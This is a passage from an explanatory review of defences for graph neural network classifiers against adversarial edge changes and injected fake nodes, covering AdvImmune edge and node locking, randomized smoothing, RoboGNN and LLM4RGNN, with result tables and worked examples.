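### How many more nodes received a certificate

When the attacker could only remove edges, locking 5 per cent of the edges increased the number of certified nodes by 12 per cent on Citeseer, 42 per cent on Cora-ML and 65 per cent on Reddit. This required locking only about 180, 400 and 350 edges respectively. Because the spanning tree was already fixed, these locks covered more than 5 per cent of the edges the attacker could otherwise remove. On Citeseer, they covered about 12 per cent. Citeseer also had the largest share of its edges fixed from the start, which may be one reason further locks helped least there.

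Attackers who can add edges are harder to stop. The next table shows the 2021 results for that setting with 1 per cent of all pairs locked. The last three rows follow from the other rows and the network sizes.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share without locks | 0.481 | 0.131 | 0.273 |
| Certified share with locks | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.398 |
| Relative increase | 32% | 102% | 46% |
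| Additional certified nodes | about 320 | about 370 | about 380 |
| Locks per additional node | about 140 | about 210 | about 245 |

The three networks gained almost the same amount in absolute terms, between 12 and 16 percentage points. Cora-ML had the largest relative increase because it started from a much lower share. The starting shares fall as the average number of edges per node rises, from Citeseer to Reddit to Cora-ML. This is expected under the budget rule, because better-connected nodes face more changes, but three networks are too few to be sure.

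In 2023, Tao and colleagues reported that locking 5 per cent of node pairs raised the share of certified nodes by 70 per cent on Citeseer, 206 per cent on Cora-ML and 93 per cent on Reddit. If the starting shares were close to those of 2021, only about 40 per cent of the nodes on Cora-ML were certified afterwards, even though the defender had locked about fifty times as many pairs as the network had edges.

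### The first locks help most

On Cora-ML, Tao and colleagues also tried a budget of only 79 locks, which certified 26 more nodes, or about three locks for each additional node. When they locked 1 per cent of pairs, the average was about 210.

The same pattern continues at higher budgets. If the 2023 experiments started from similar shares, five times as many locks produced only about twice as many additional certificates on each of the three networks. The comparison is rough because the selection algorithm had improved and the researchers had retrained the model. If anything, the better algorithm should have made the later locks look more productive.

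Two factors can explain the decline. AdvImmune locks the most valuable pairs first, so the remaining pairs are less valuable. The attacker can also replace a blocked addition with another one. On Cora-ML, a node of degree 10 lacks an edge to 2,799 other nodes, and the defender would have to lock all of those pairs to rule out additions at that node.

The result for 79 locks is therefore more relevant than the one for 395,000 to a defender who can lock only a limited number of pairs. Those 79 locks certify fewer than 1 per cent of the nodes in Cora-ML, but an organisation could plausibly check and maintain that many. Locking individual pairs to protect the whole network soon becomes impractical if the attacker can add edges.

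### Which pairs the algorithm picks

The locked edges tend to connect different parts of the graph. In 2021, Tao and colleagues found that they had high betweenness, meaning that many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass along them. In the 2023 study, the two ends of a locked edge shared fewer neighbours than the ends of other edges. Many locked edges run from a well-connected node to nodes that share no neighbours with it.

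The gradient formula accounts for this. In a tight cluster, a node's neighbours are connected to one another, so a walker ends up in much the same places whichever neighbour it visits first. Deleting one of these edges therefore has little effect, and the term xⱼ − x̄ᵢ is close to zero. An edge to a node with no common neighbours leads to a part of the graph that the walker would otherwise rarely reach, so the term can be large.

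Locks concentrate around well-connected nodes partly because of the experimental rules. The attacker can change only the outgoing connections of nodes with at least seven edges, and AdvImmune can choose only among pairs that the attack changes, so every lock must start at one of these nodes. If the attacker could make the same number of changes at every node, the pattern could be different.

The two ends of a locked edge usually have dissimilar features. On Cora-ML, the similarity for most locked edges is between 0 and 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. Only about 60 per cent of the edges that AdvImmune locks join papers of the same class, compared with more than 80 per cent of all edges. The other 40 per cent or so connect papers from different classes, and one might expect a defender to want those edges removed.

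Tao and colleagues suggest that such edges are useful because the matrix inverse in π-PPNP lets every edge influence the weights of distant nodes, and they consider the finding worth further study. A simpler explanation is that there are more than two classes. Suppose node t belongs to class A and is most easily misclassified as C. A neighbour from class B might have a score of 1 for A, 4 for B and −3 for C, so it favours A over C by 4 points despite having a different label from t. If the other neighbours of t favour A by less, an attacker trying to get t classified as C should delete the edge to this neighbour, and the defender should lock it.

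This profile comes from the run with 79 locks on Cora-ML, so it describes only the most valuable pairs, not the hundreds of thousands more locked at larger budgets. Tao and colleagues report similar results on Citeseer and Reddit but don't give the figures.

### Why simpler rules do worse

Tao and colleagues compared AdvImmune-Edge with several simple rules for choosing pairs. At the same budget, every rule led to far fewer certified nodes than AdvImmune-Edge did, so its simulated attacks don't waste computing time.

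Locking pairs at random worked poorly on all three networks. At a budget of 5 per cent, a random selection has a one in twenty chance of blocking any particular change, and the attacker can usually make another change of similar value instead. Many random locks also fall on nodes that the attacker has no budget to change.

Choosing pairs at random from the simulated attack worked better, because every lock then blocks a change the attacker wanted to make. It still performed much worse than AdvImmune-Edge. Both methods use the simulated attack, so the gap comes from AdvImmune-Edge's ranking by gradient and possibly from its repeated simulations.

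Attackers often remove edges within a class and add edges between classes. A more intuitive approach is to counter this by locking existing edges between nodes of the same class with very similar features, and unconnected pairs from different classes with very dissimilar features. Tao and colleagues tried this with two standard measures, Jaccard and cosine similarity, and both versions did worse than the random choice from the simulated attack. A rule based on the overlap between the two nodes' neighbours did about as poorly.

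The similarity rules fail because they measure how alike i and j are, whereas the damage from a change depends on how j compares with the *other* neighbours of i and on how many walkers pass through i. An edge between two very similar papers often sits inside a cluster where it is redundant. A citation network also contains a huge number of unconnected pairs of papers from different classes with hardly a word in common. Locking the least similar pairs uses up the budget on connections the attacker may never have wanted to add.

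Tao and colleagues also compared AdvImmune-Edge with robust training, in which the defender changes the model's weights to enlarge the worst-case margins. They tested two versions of robust training with different loss functions, which performed about equally well. AdvImmune-Edge certified more nodes than either version once it had locked 0.5 per cent of pairs, which is about 22,000 locks on Citeseer, 39,000 on Cora-ML and 47,000 on Reddit. It needed a larger budget to overtake robust training on the average worst-case margin, which robust training optimizes directly.

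The result supports AdvImmune-Edge only if attackers cannot change the locked node pairs. Robust training leaves the attacker free to make all the original changes, while immunization rules out tens of thousands of them. The comparison suggests that preventing many changes certifies more nodes than training the model to withstand them, but it does not show which approach would be cheaper or easier for an organisation.

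### Locks for other kinds of model

AdvImmune applies only to models like π-PPNP, because its certificate covers only those models. A defender with an ordinary graph convolutional network could still lock the pairs that AdvImmune picks for a π-PPNP model trained on the same data, but would not know how many of the network's predictions that guarantees.

Randomized smoothing could remove this restriction. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, extended it from images to graphs and proved a guarantee that holds for any GNN. The smoothed model predicts the class that the GNN outputs most often across many randomly altered copies of the graph. Changing a few edges can shift the distribution of these copies only slightly, so a class with a large enough majority is certain to keep it. On the Cora network,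 49 per cent of a smoothed graph convolutional network's predictions were both correct and certified against an attacker who could add or delete any 15 edges (a certified accuracy of 0.49).

This figure is not comparable with the shares for AdvImmune. The limit of 15 changes applies to the whole graph, whereas the rule of degree minus 6 allows 15 changes at a single node with 21 edges.

Locks also have no obvious role in the guarantee by Wang and colleagues, which treats the model as a black box and depends only on how many edges change. If a defender locks some pairs but the attacker can still make 15 changes elsewhere, the guarantee for 15 changes stays the same. The defender could, however, stop altering the locked pairs in the random copies. The copies would then resemble the original graph more closely, and the votes might agree more often, which would raise the number of changes that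 the prediction can withstand. The best pairs to lock would be those whose random alteration disturbs the vote most, and these may not be the pairs that AdvImmune selects.

Tao and colleagues suggest future research on immunization for randomized smoothing. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a method.

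## Does locking whole nodes stop attackers who create fake accounts?

Locking whole nodes only partly stops these attackers. A fake account cannot connect to a locked node, but it can still influence that node's prediction through unlocked neighbours. When Tao and colleagues locked 10 per cent of the nodes in three networks, two of the three node injection attacks they tested changed none of the targeted predictions. The third and strongest still changed 42 per cent of them on the Cora-ML citation network. The certificate behind the locks does not cover new nodes, so these results are not guaranteed.

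### What a locked node forbids

The mask for locking pairs has one entry for each ordered pair of existing nodes. If an attacker adds 50 accounts to Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes, this creates 281,000 ordered pairs between a new account and an old one. The mask has no entries for these pairs, so locking old pairs does not protect them.

An attacker can also use a fake account to get around a locked pair. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works for a simplified linear GNN. Instead of adding an edge between u and v, the attacker injects a node w, connects it to both, and chooses its features so that the effect on u is the same. Changing the features further can do more damage than the edge would have. Chen and colleagues prove that, without any defence, injection can do at least as much harm as changing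 edges, without a larger budget.

To lock whole nodes, the defender uses a list m with one entry per node, 0 for a locked node and 1 for any other:

Â = A + A′ ∘ (m mᵀ)

The mask entry for the pair from i to j is now mᵢ × mⱼ, so an attacker can change the pair only if neither node is locked. The attacker therefore cannot delete a locked node's edges or add new ones. This also applies to fake accounts created later. A fake account has an entry of 1, but its product with a locked node's 0 is 0, so the attacker cannot connect the two.

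In the earlier averaging example, fully protecting one node took 51 locks on pairs. Locking the node itself gives the same protection with one lock, and fifty new hostile accounts would make no difference, because that model uses only direct neighbours.

π-PPNP also takes account of more distant nodes. In the example with four accounts, the fraudster t has a margin of 2 and one neighbour, the accomplice a. Suppose the defender locks t, and the attacker connects a fake account to a in both directions. If the fake account's own score is −7, like that of the honest account b, the margin of t falls to 1.33. If the attacker can find features that give it a score of −26, the margin falls to −0.25 and the model classifies t as honest. Locking a as well would prevent this.

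Locking a node does not guarantee that the node itself becomes certified robust. When Tao and colleagues locked two nodes in the karate club network, eleven more members became certified robust, but one of the locked nodes did not. Its worst-case margin rose from −2.35 to −0.02, just short of certification.

### Five per cent of nodes is not five per cent of pairs

If the defender locks a share p of the nodes, a pair stays open only when both of its nodes are among the remaining 1 − p. The share of locked pairs is therefore

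1 − (1 − p)²

Locking 5 per cent of nodes locks about 9.75 per cent of all pairs (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975), and locking 10 per cent of nodes locks 19 per cent. On Cora-ML, locking 5 per cent of nodes means locking 140 nodes and about 770,000 ordered pairs, compared with 395,000 for a budget of 5 per cent of pairs. A defender would match that budget by locking about 2.5 per cent of nodes.

The same applies to the karate club, where locking two edges certified only four more members. The two locked nodes appear in 132 of the network's 1,156 ordered pairs of nodes.

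Counting locked nodes is fairer if an organisation can freeze an account with one setting. If every blocked connection has a drawback, for example because a customer wanted to make it, the organisation should count pairs instead.

### Why the gradient is a poor guide to nodes

AdvImmune-Edge chooses which node pairs to lock by ranking them with a gradient computed as if the attacker will not respond. Tao and colleagues consider this tolerable for pairs, because locking one pair changes the attack little. Locking a node blocks thousands of pairs (5,619 on Cora-ML), so the attack that follows can be quite different.

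The example with four accounts shows how large the error can be. The attacker can add one edge from t to either b or c, and prefers b. Only the pair t and b has a nonzero gradient, which counts equally towards both nodes.

| Locked account | Value from the gradient | Actual gain in the sum of worst-case margins |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1.65 | 3.86 |
| b | 1.65 | 0.43 |
| a or c | 0 | 0 |

Locking t leaves the attacker with no moves, whereas locking b only makes the attacker connect t to c instead. The gradient gives no way to distinguish these cases.

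The problem is likely to be common in larger networks. When policy iteration scores a new edge from i to j, only the term xⱼ depends on the destination. For a given pair of classes, the attacker's best destinations are therefore the same for every node it can change, apart from those the node already connects to. Such a destination has a high gradient because many new edges lead to it, but if the defender locks it, the attacker can redirect all of them to the next best one. If the defender instead locks the node where an edge starts, local budgets prevent the attacker from using that node's unused changes elsewhere.

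### How AdvImmune-Node selects nodes

Tao and colleagues therefore designed AdvImmune-Node around the robustness gain, which measures what a lock achieves after the attacker has responded:

Δⱼ = J(m with j also locked) − J(m)

J is the sum of worst-case margins over all nodes, as before. The algorithm finds a new worst-case graph for each of the two terms, so calculating a gain takes far more computation than reading off a gradient. Two shortcuts reduce the number of gains it has to calculate.

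1. Simulate the attack without locks and calculate the gradient for every node.
2. Put the nodes with the largest gradient values on a shortlist.
3. Calculate the robustness gain of each shortlisted node.
4. Take the node with the largest recorded gain and recalculate that gain under the current locks.
5. If it is still the largest on the list, lock the node and remove it from the list. Otherwise, return to step 4.
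6. Continue from step 4 until the budget runs out.

The gradient is now used only to shortlist nodes. In the example, both t and b would make the shortlist, and t would rank first by robustness gain.

Steps 4 and 5 are called a lazy update because they leave most of the recorded gains out of date. The algorithm usually needs one or two recalculations per lock, and rarely three or four. Selecting 140 nodes on Cora-ML therefore takes roughly 140 to 280 simulated attacks, plus one for each node on the shortlist. AdvImmune-Edge uses about 100 simulated attacks.

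A lazy update is guaranteed to find the largest gain only if gains never grow as the defender adds locks. Here they can grow. With the fifty interchangeable hostile nodes, only the 49th lock helped, and an outdated gain of zero would keep the node for that lock at the bottom of the list.

Tao and colleagues checked the shortcuts by recalculating the gain of every node for a budget of 11 locks, and the algorithm chose the same 11 nodes as it did with the shortcuts. This is good evidence that the shortcuts lose little at small budgets. The 11 nodes still may not be the best possible set, because both procedures choose one node at a time.

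### How many more nodes received a certificate

The certified results use the same model and attacker as those for locked pairs. With 5 per cent of nodes locked, the number of certified nodes rose by 79 per cent on the Citeseer citation network. The increases on Reddit and Cora-ML were 294 and 100 per cent, but the paper is inconsistent about which network had which increase. Its introduction reports the 294 per cent increase for Reddit. The results section lists the increases in the order 79, 100 and 294, but then says the share of certified nodes grew "nearly three times" on Cora-ML.

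The larger figure, 294 per cent, almost certainly belongs to Cora-ML. In the 2021 experiments, 27.3 per cent of Reddit's nodes had a certificate before any locking, and an increase of 294 per cent would bring that to an impossible 108 per cent. On Cora-ML, Tao and colleagues report that locking 28 nodes certified 420 more. If the starting share was again about 13 per cent, that is an increase of 114 per cent, and further locks cannot lower it to 100 per cent. The researchers retrained the model between the two papers, so the starting shares may have shifted a little.

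The table uses this reading and compares the increases with those from locked pairs.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes locked at 5% | about 105 | about 140 | about 153 |
| Pairs this locks | 434,000 | 770,000 | 918,000 |
| Increase in certified nodes | 79% | 294% | 100% |
| Increase with 5% of pairs locked | 70% | 206% | 93% |

Locking nodes gives the larger increase on every network, but it locks almost twice as many pairs. On Citeseer and Reddit, the additional gain is small given how many more pairs are locked. Node locks look much better per decision. On Cora-ML, the first 28 certified an average of 15 more nodes each, though the average is about eight at 5 per cent.

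The rule that sets the attacker's budget makes locking nodes more effective. Only nodes with at least seven edges have a budget, so locking all of them would leave the attacker with no permitted changes, and every node would be certified. Each lock on a well-connected node removes a large part of the total budget. An attacker who could make a few changes at every node would be harder to stop this way.

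AdvImmune-Node certified more nodes than robust training once it had locked 0.5 per cent of nodes on Citeseer and Cora-ML, and 1.5 per cent on Reddit. It also beat every simpler rule for choosing nodes, the best of which was to lock those with the highest betweenness. The nodes it locked on Cora-ML also tend to have high betweenness, and include the best-connected paper in the network. Only about 25 per cent of them share a label with their neighbours, compared with about 70 per cent of all nodes.

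Locking nodes also protected accuracy better than locking pairs against metattack, which the defender had not simulated. On Citeseer, accuracy after the attack was 72.5 per cent with 5 per cent of nodes locked, compared with 61.4 per cent with locked pairs and 64.2 per cent without locks. Locking nodes protected twice as many pairs, which may explain part of the difference. It probably also helped that locking a node blocks changes the simulation did not predict, whereas AdvImmune-Edge locks only pairs that its simulated attack would change. Locked pairs did better against the simulated attack on all three networks.

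### The test with injected nodes

Tao and colleagues tested node injection on 50 target nodes in each network. They chose the targets from nodes that a separately trained model classified correctly, taking the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and thirty at random. The attacker could add 50 malicious nodes, each with the network's average number of edges. The immune budget was 10 per cent of nodes or 10 per cent of pairs.

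The test used three attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) optimizes the malicious nodes' features in repeated small steps. TDGIA picks vulnerable places to connect its nodes, then optimizes the nodes' features. G-NIA was designed to do great damage with a single injected node.

The defender knew the 50 targets in advance. AdvImmune-Node and AdvImmune-Edge maximized the worst-case margins of those nodes, and the rival defences used the same nodes as training data. In the versions that the tables label "with G-NIA features", the defender also prepared on a graph containing features that G-NIA had generated. Because there are 50 targets, each counts for 0.02 of the total.

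Accuracy without an attack and under G-NIA, the strongest attack:

| Defence | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, G-NIA | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, G-NIA | Reddit, clean | Reddit, G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Robust training, cross-entropy loss | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| The same, with G-NIA features | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
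| Robust training, hinge loss | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| The same, with G-NIA features | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| FLAG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RobustGNN | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GNNGuard | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Locked pairs | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Locked nodes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
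| Locked nodes, with G-NIA features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy under the other two attacks:

| Defence | Citeseer, PGD | Citeseer, TDGIA | Cora-ML, PGD | Cora-ML, TDGIA | Reddit, PGD | Reddit, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Robust training, cross-entropy loss | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| The same, with G-NIA features | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
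| Robust training, hinge loss | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| The same, with G-NIA features | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FLAG | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| RobustGNN | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GNNGuard | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Locked pairs | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Locked nodes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
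| Locked nodes, with G-NIA features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FLAG trains the model on altered features. RobustGNN and GNNGuard modify the model itself, and GNNGuard does so by giving less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

Locked pairs made no difference in eight of the nine cases, as the mask formula implies. In the ninth, TDGIA on Reddit, accuracy was 0.66 with locked pairs and 0.60 without them. The locks cannot explain this difference, so it probably reflects chance in the attack. Gaps of two or three targets between other defences may also be due to chance.

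Locking nodes kept all 50 targets correctly classified under the PGD and TDGIA attacks on every network, which no other defence did. Under G-NIA on Cora-ML, it kept only 29 correct, fewer than GNNGuard, RobustGNN or robust training with the hinge loss. When the defender prepared using G-NIA's features, locking nodes kept 46 correct, compared with 47 for GNNGuard.

### What the defender's advance knowledge changes

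A defender who can lock 10 per cent of the nodes benefits greatly from knowing the targets. On Cora-ML, that budget is 281 locks for 50 targets. Nodes there have 5.7 neighbours on average, so 50 typical targets would have at most about 285 neighbours between them. The budget is therefore nearly enough to lock every target and all its neighbours. By the same estimate, it is more than enough on Reddit. A defender who had to protect the whole network with 281 locks could not concentrate them this way, so the perfect scores under PGD and TDGIA are little evidence of how well locking would work in that case.

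The assumption is even harder to satisfy in fraud detection. The defender often wants to protect the prediction that a fraudster is fraudulent, but would need to lock the right accounts before knowing who the fraudsters are.

The competing defences were also given the targets, but it is not clear that this helped. Robust training with the cross-entropy loss classified only 28 per cent of the Cora-ML targets correctly without any attack. The same method reached 77.5 per cent on that network in the experiments on edge changes. Training on 50 hand-picked nodes probably caused the low accuracy, so these results understate how well robust training works.

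Adding G-NIA's features to the graph gives the defender a sample of the attack that follows. Without them, AdvImmune-Node simulates attacks using only existing nodes, whose scores may be much less extreme than those of a node designed to mislead. The added features let it find the unlocked neighbours through which such a node would do the most harm. The 0.92 on Cora-ML therefore applies to a defender who has already seen the attacker's methods, whereas GNNGuard reached 0.94 without them. For an unfamiliar attack of similar strength, 0.58 is the more relevant figure.

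GNNGuard relies on malicious nodes looking different from their neighbours, whereas a lock blocks a connection whatever the fake account looks like. When Chen and colleagues modified the TDGIA attack so that its nodes resembled their neighbours, accuracy on the Cora citation network under the best defence of GNNGuard's type fell from 83.4 to 57.0 per cent.

Tao and colleagues do not say that the attackers knew which nodes the defender had locked. An attacker who knew would connect to the unlocked neighbours of locked targets instead of the targets themselves. Only a certificate that covers new nodes could rule out the success of such an attack. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* offers one. It raised the share of nodes certified as robust on Citeseer from 0 to 81.2 per cent when the injected nodes numbered 5 per cent of the graph. AdvImmune-Node has no comparable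 guarantee.

### The cost of freezing an account

A locked account cannot gain or lose connections. In a citation network, locking a published paper would not affect its reference list, which does not change anyway, but it would prevent new papers from citing it. Locking would also stop bank customers from paying new recipients, and members of a social network from adding or dropping friends. Because AdvImmune-Node tends to choose important, well-connected nodes, it would often lock the accounts that honest newcomers most want to reach. In a network of a million accounts, a budget of 5 per cent would lock 50,000 of them.

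An organisation could let people connect as they like and freeze only the copy of the graph that the model uses. Users would notice nothing, but the frozen copy would exclude real evidence along with the fake. If a locked account later joined a fraud ring, its links to the other members would be missing from that copy. To avoid this, reviewers could check each new connection before adding it to the model's copy, but they would have to recognise fake accounts themselves, and their work would grow with the network.

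## When do added edges make a prediction harder to change?

An added edge makes a node's prediction harder to change when the new neighbour supports the node's class over the rival class. In a model that takes plain averages, if the new neighbour supports the node's class as strongly as each of the attacker's nodes supports the rival class, the attacker must make one more change. The methods with published results mostly add edges to repair a graph after an attack. One of them, RoboGNN, also offers a robustness guarantee, but the guarantee depends on locking edges as well as adding them.

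### The rule for plain averaging

The following rule is a simplification for illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose a node has n inputs, counting itself, and the model averages their scores. Each score measures how much that input favours the node's class over one rival class, and the average is the node's margin m, so the scores add up to n·m. An attacker who connects k hostile nodes, each with a score of −c, lowers the total to n·m − k·c. The prediction holds as long as

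k < n·m / c

If the defender first connects the node to a neighbour with score s, the total becomes n·m + s and the limit rises by s/c. A neighbour that scores strongly for the same class, with s = c, offsets one hostile node. A neutral neighbour, with s = 0, leaves the limit unchanged. A neighbour that the defender wrongly expected to help, with s = −c, does as much harm as a hostile edge.

The margin on the clean graph is a poor measure of this protection. A node with four inputs of +1 has a margin of 1 and withstands three added hostile inputs of strength 1. Adding a fifth input of +1 leaves the margin at 1, but the node now withstands four. Adding a neutral input instead would lower the margin to 0.8, and the node would still withstand three.

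Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation*, prove a related result for a GNN with two rounds of averaging and no non-linear step. They assume that every node has the same number of edges, and compare the effects of connecting new same-class and other-class nodes to a target. Let g be the share of the target's edges that lead to its own class minus the share that lead to other classes. Their formula then simplifies to

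(margin gained from same-class edges) / (margin lost from other-class edges) = (1 − g) / (1 + g)

At g = 0.6, a friendly edge raises the margin a quarter as much as a hostile edge lowers it. Plain averaging gives the same ratio for scores of +1 and −1, with m in place of g. This is compatible with the one-for-one rule, because adding one friendly and one hostile edge leaves the total unchanged. Zhu and colleagues use the result to justify removing suspicious edges, and their method adds no edges.

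### When the defender has to guess

π-PPNP computes each node's own score from its features alone, so a defender can check a potential neighbour's score before adding an edge. If the defender instead picks neighbours by class and then retrains the model, they have to guess which nodes will support the prediction.

Suppose there are two classes, the defender knows the target's class, and guesses about other nodes are correct with probability a. An added edge then offsets one hostile edge with probability a and acts as another with probability 1 − a. On average it is worth

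a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

hostile edges. At 80 per cent accuracy this is 0.6, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

If the defender also has to guess the target's class, with the same accuracy and independent errors, the two nodes have the same true class with probability a² + (1 − a)². The average value of an added edge falls to (2a − 1)², or 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, so five added edges offset fewer than two hostile ones. Wrong guesses do less harm on average when there are many classes, because the neighbour may belong to a third class that favours neither side.

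A wrong guess about the target affects all its new edges at once, which is another risk the average doesn't show. If the model mistakes a fraudster for an honest customer and the defender connects that account to five honest ones, all five edges reinforce the mistake.

### Where the rule breaks down

In π-PPNP, the margin of node i depends on its neighbours' margins as well as on its own score sᵢ:

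m(i) = (1 − α)·sᵢ + α·(average of m(j) over the neighbours j of i)

A new edge from i to j raises m(i) only if m(j) is above the average for i's current neighbours. The neighbour's margin matters because it includes the influence of everything around it. In the earlier example with four accounts, the fraudster t has a margin of 2. Suppose the defender adds an edge from t to another fraudster, whose own score is 4 but whose margin is −1 because its only edge leads to the honest account b. The new edge lowers t's margin to 0.86. Plain averaging, which uses only the score of 4, would have predicted an improvement.

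The attacker can create this situation after the defender has finished. If the attacker connects a protective neighbour to hostile nodes, the neighbour's margin falls, and the target's margin falls by part of that amount even though its own edges have not changed.

π-PPNP can also be more forgiving than plain averaging. The node's own score keeps a weight of 1 − α however many neighbours the attacker adds. If (1 − α)·sᵢ is larger than α times the hostile neighbours' strength, no number of hostile edges from i can reverse the prediction. At the usual α of 0.85, though, the node's own score has to be more than 5.7 times as strong as the hostile margins.

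A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights a node's neighbours unequally. In each round, the edge between u and v has weight 1/√(nᵤ·nᵥ), where nᵤ and nᵥ are the number of inputs to each node, counting the node itself. If a target has 4 inputs, a neighbour that also has 4 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with 100 gets 0.05. A fake account whose only edge leads to the target has 2 inputs and gets a weight of 0.35. A protective edge to a well-connected, well-known account may therefore offset only a fraction of the effect of a hostile edge from a new account.

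### RoboGNN adds links that it also locks

*RoboGNN* (Guan, Ma and Wu, 2022) combines changes to the graph with locks and robust training. The method takes a graph, a classifier, a set of target nodes and a vulnerable set of node pairs that the attacker may change. A graph and its classifier are (p, θ)-robust if at least a share θ of the targets keep a positive worst-case margin when the attacker changes up to p vulnerable pairs. *RoboGNN* defines the margin for a node's true class, whereas the earlier certificates protect the predicted class.

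RoboGNN returns a modified graph, a retrained classifier and a protection set L, which contains the vulnerable pairs that the defender must lock. It works as follows:

1. Use policy iteration to find the targets whose worst-case margin is not positive.
2. Take the failing target whose margin is closest to zero.
3. Try locking each nearby vulnerable pair while assuming that the attacker changes all the others. Add to L the pair whose lock gives the target the highest worst-case margin, then go on to the next failing target.
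4. Adjust the graph by gradient descent to reduce a robust loss, with a penalty for straying from the graph it started with.
5. Correct the adjusted graph wherever it disagrees with L. If a locked edge is missing, insert it.
6. Retrain the classifier with the same robust loss and repeat until the share of robust targets reaches θ or there are no more pairs to lock.

The robust loss is an ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for every worst-case margin below a chosen positive threshold. Unlike AdvImmune, RoboGNN starts with the failing targets whose worst-case margins are closest to zero, which suits a defender who wants to certify as many targets as possible.

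RoboGNN adds edges as well as protecting them, as step 5 shows. It also locks the edges it inserts, so they differ from protective edges that the attacker can still delete. The gradient step may change other connections too. Guan and colleagues try to keep L as small as possible because each lock takes effort to maintain.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change the locked pairs or any pair outside the vulnerable set. On the Cora citation network, the vulnerable set contained 1,650 pairs, less than 0.05 per cent of all node pairs. Because the margin uses personalized PageRank, it certifies models like π-PPNP but not the GCNs in Guan and colleagues' experiments.

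The single cap p on all changes creates a further difficulty. Guan and colleagues show that verifying (p, θ)-robustness is NP-hard, but they use policy iteration to search for the worst changes. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved this method exact only for separate budgets at each node, and the conference paper describes the changes it selects as those "most likely" to minimise the margin. If the search misses a worse combination, a positive result does not prove robustness. This matters less when p is close to the size of the vulnerable set, as on Pubmed, because the cap then rules out few attacks.

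### What RoboGNN achieved

Guan and colleagues used a mixture of attacks to alter up to 30 per cent of the edges in three citation networks, then gave RoboGNN the damaged graphs. The main results therefore show how well RoboGNN recovers from an attack.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Vulnerable pairs | 1,650 | 1,200 | 376 |
| Changes allowed (p) | 177 | 848 | 370 |
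| Required share of robust targets (θ) | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| GCN accuracy, before and after RoboGNN | 44.1 → 76.7 | 39.7 → 54.0 | 49.7 → 65.4 |
| π-PPNP accuracy, before and after RoboGNN | 43.0 → 75.9 | 50.0 → 56.9 | 40.8 → 43.9 |
| GCN retrained on the attacked graph, then on the corrected one | 71.3 → 73.1 | 51.0 → 56.1 | 64.1 → 65.0 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which Guan and colleagues used L to correct the attacked graph and then trained an ordinary GCN on it. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. With a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it rose by 1.9 points on Cora, 0.3 on Citeseer and not at all on Pubmed. The starting accuracies differ too much from those in the main experiment for a direct comparison, but the corrected links probably account for only a small part of the improvement in the main experiment.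 Robust training and the other changes to the graph presumably account for more.

On Cora, accuracy rose from 51 to 57 per cent as the maximum size of L grew from 20 to 100 links. When attackers had changed 10 to 20 per cent of the edges, RoboGNN was also more accurate than robust training of π-PPNP and Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaner graph while it trains the classifier. The conference paper doesn't test the added links without the locks, so it doesn't show how much protection the links would provide alone.

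### Methods that add edges after an attack

Large language models can suggest edges when the nodes have text, such as the abstracts of papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced LLM4RGNN to repair graphs that an attacker has already changed. They asked GPT-4 to rate how relevant the two ends of an edge were to each other, on a scale from 1 to 6, and to explain each rating. They removed ratings that contradicted the known attacks, then used the remaining ratings and explanations to fine-tune a smaller model, Mistral-7B.

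The smaller model rates every edge in the attacked graph, and LLM4RGNN removes those with low ratings. Rating every unconnected pair this way would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues use the ratings to train a lightweight edge predictor. The predictor compares numerical summaries of two nodes' texts and estimates how likely it is that the nodes should be connected. For each node, LLM4RGNN then adds at most K missing edges, choosing the most probable ones above a threshold.

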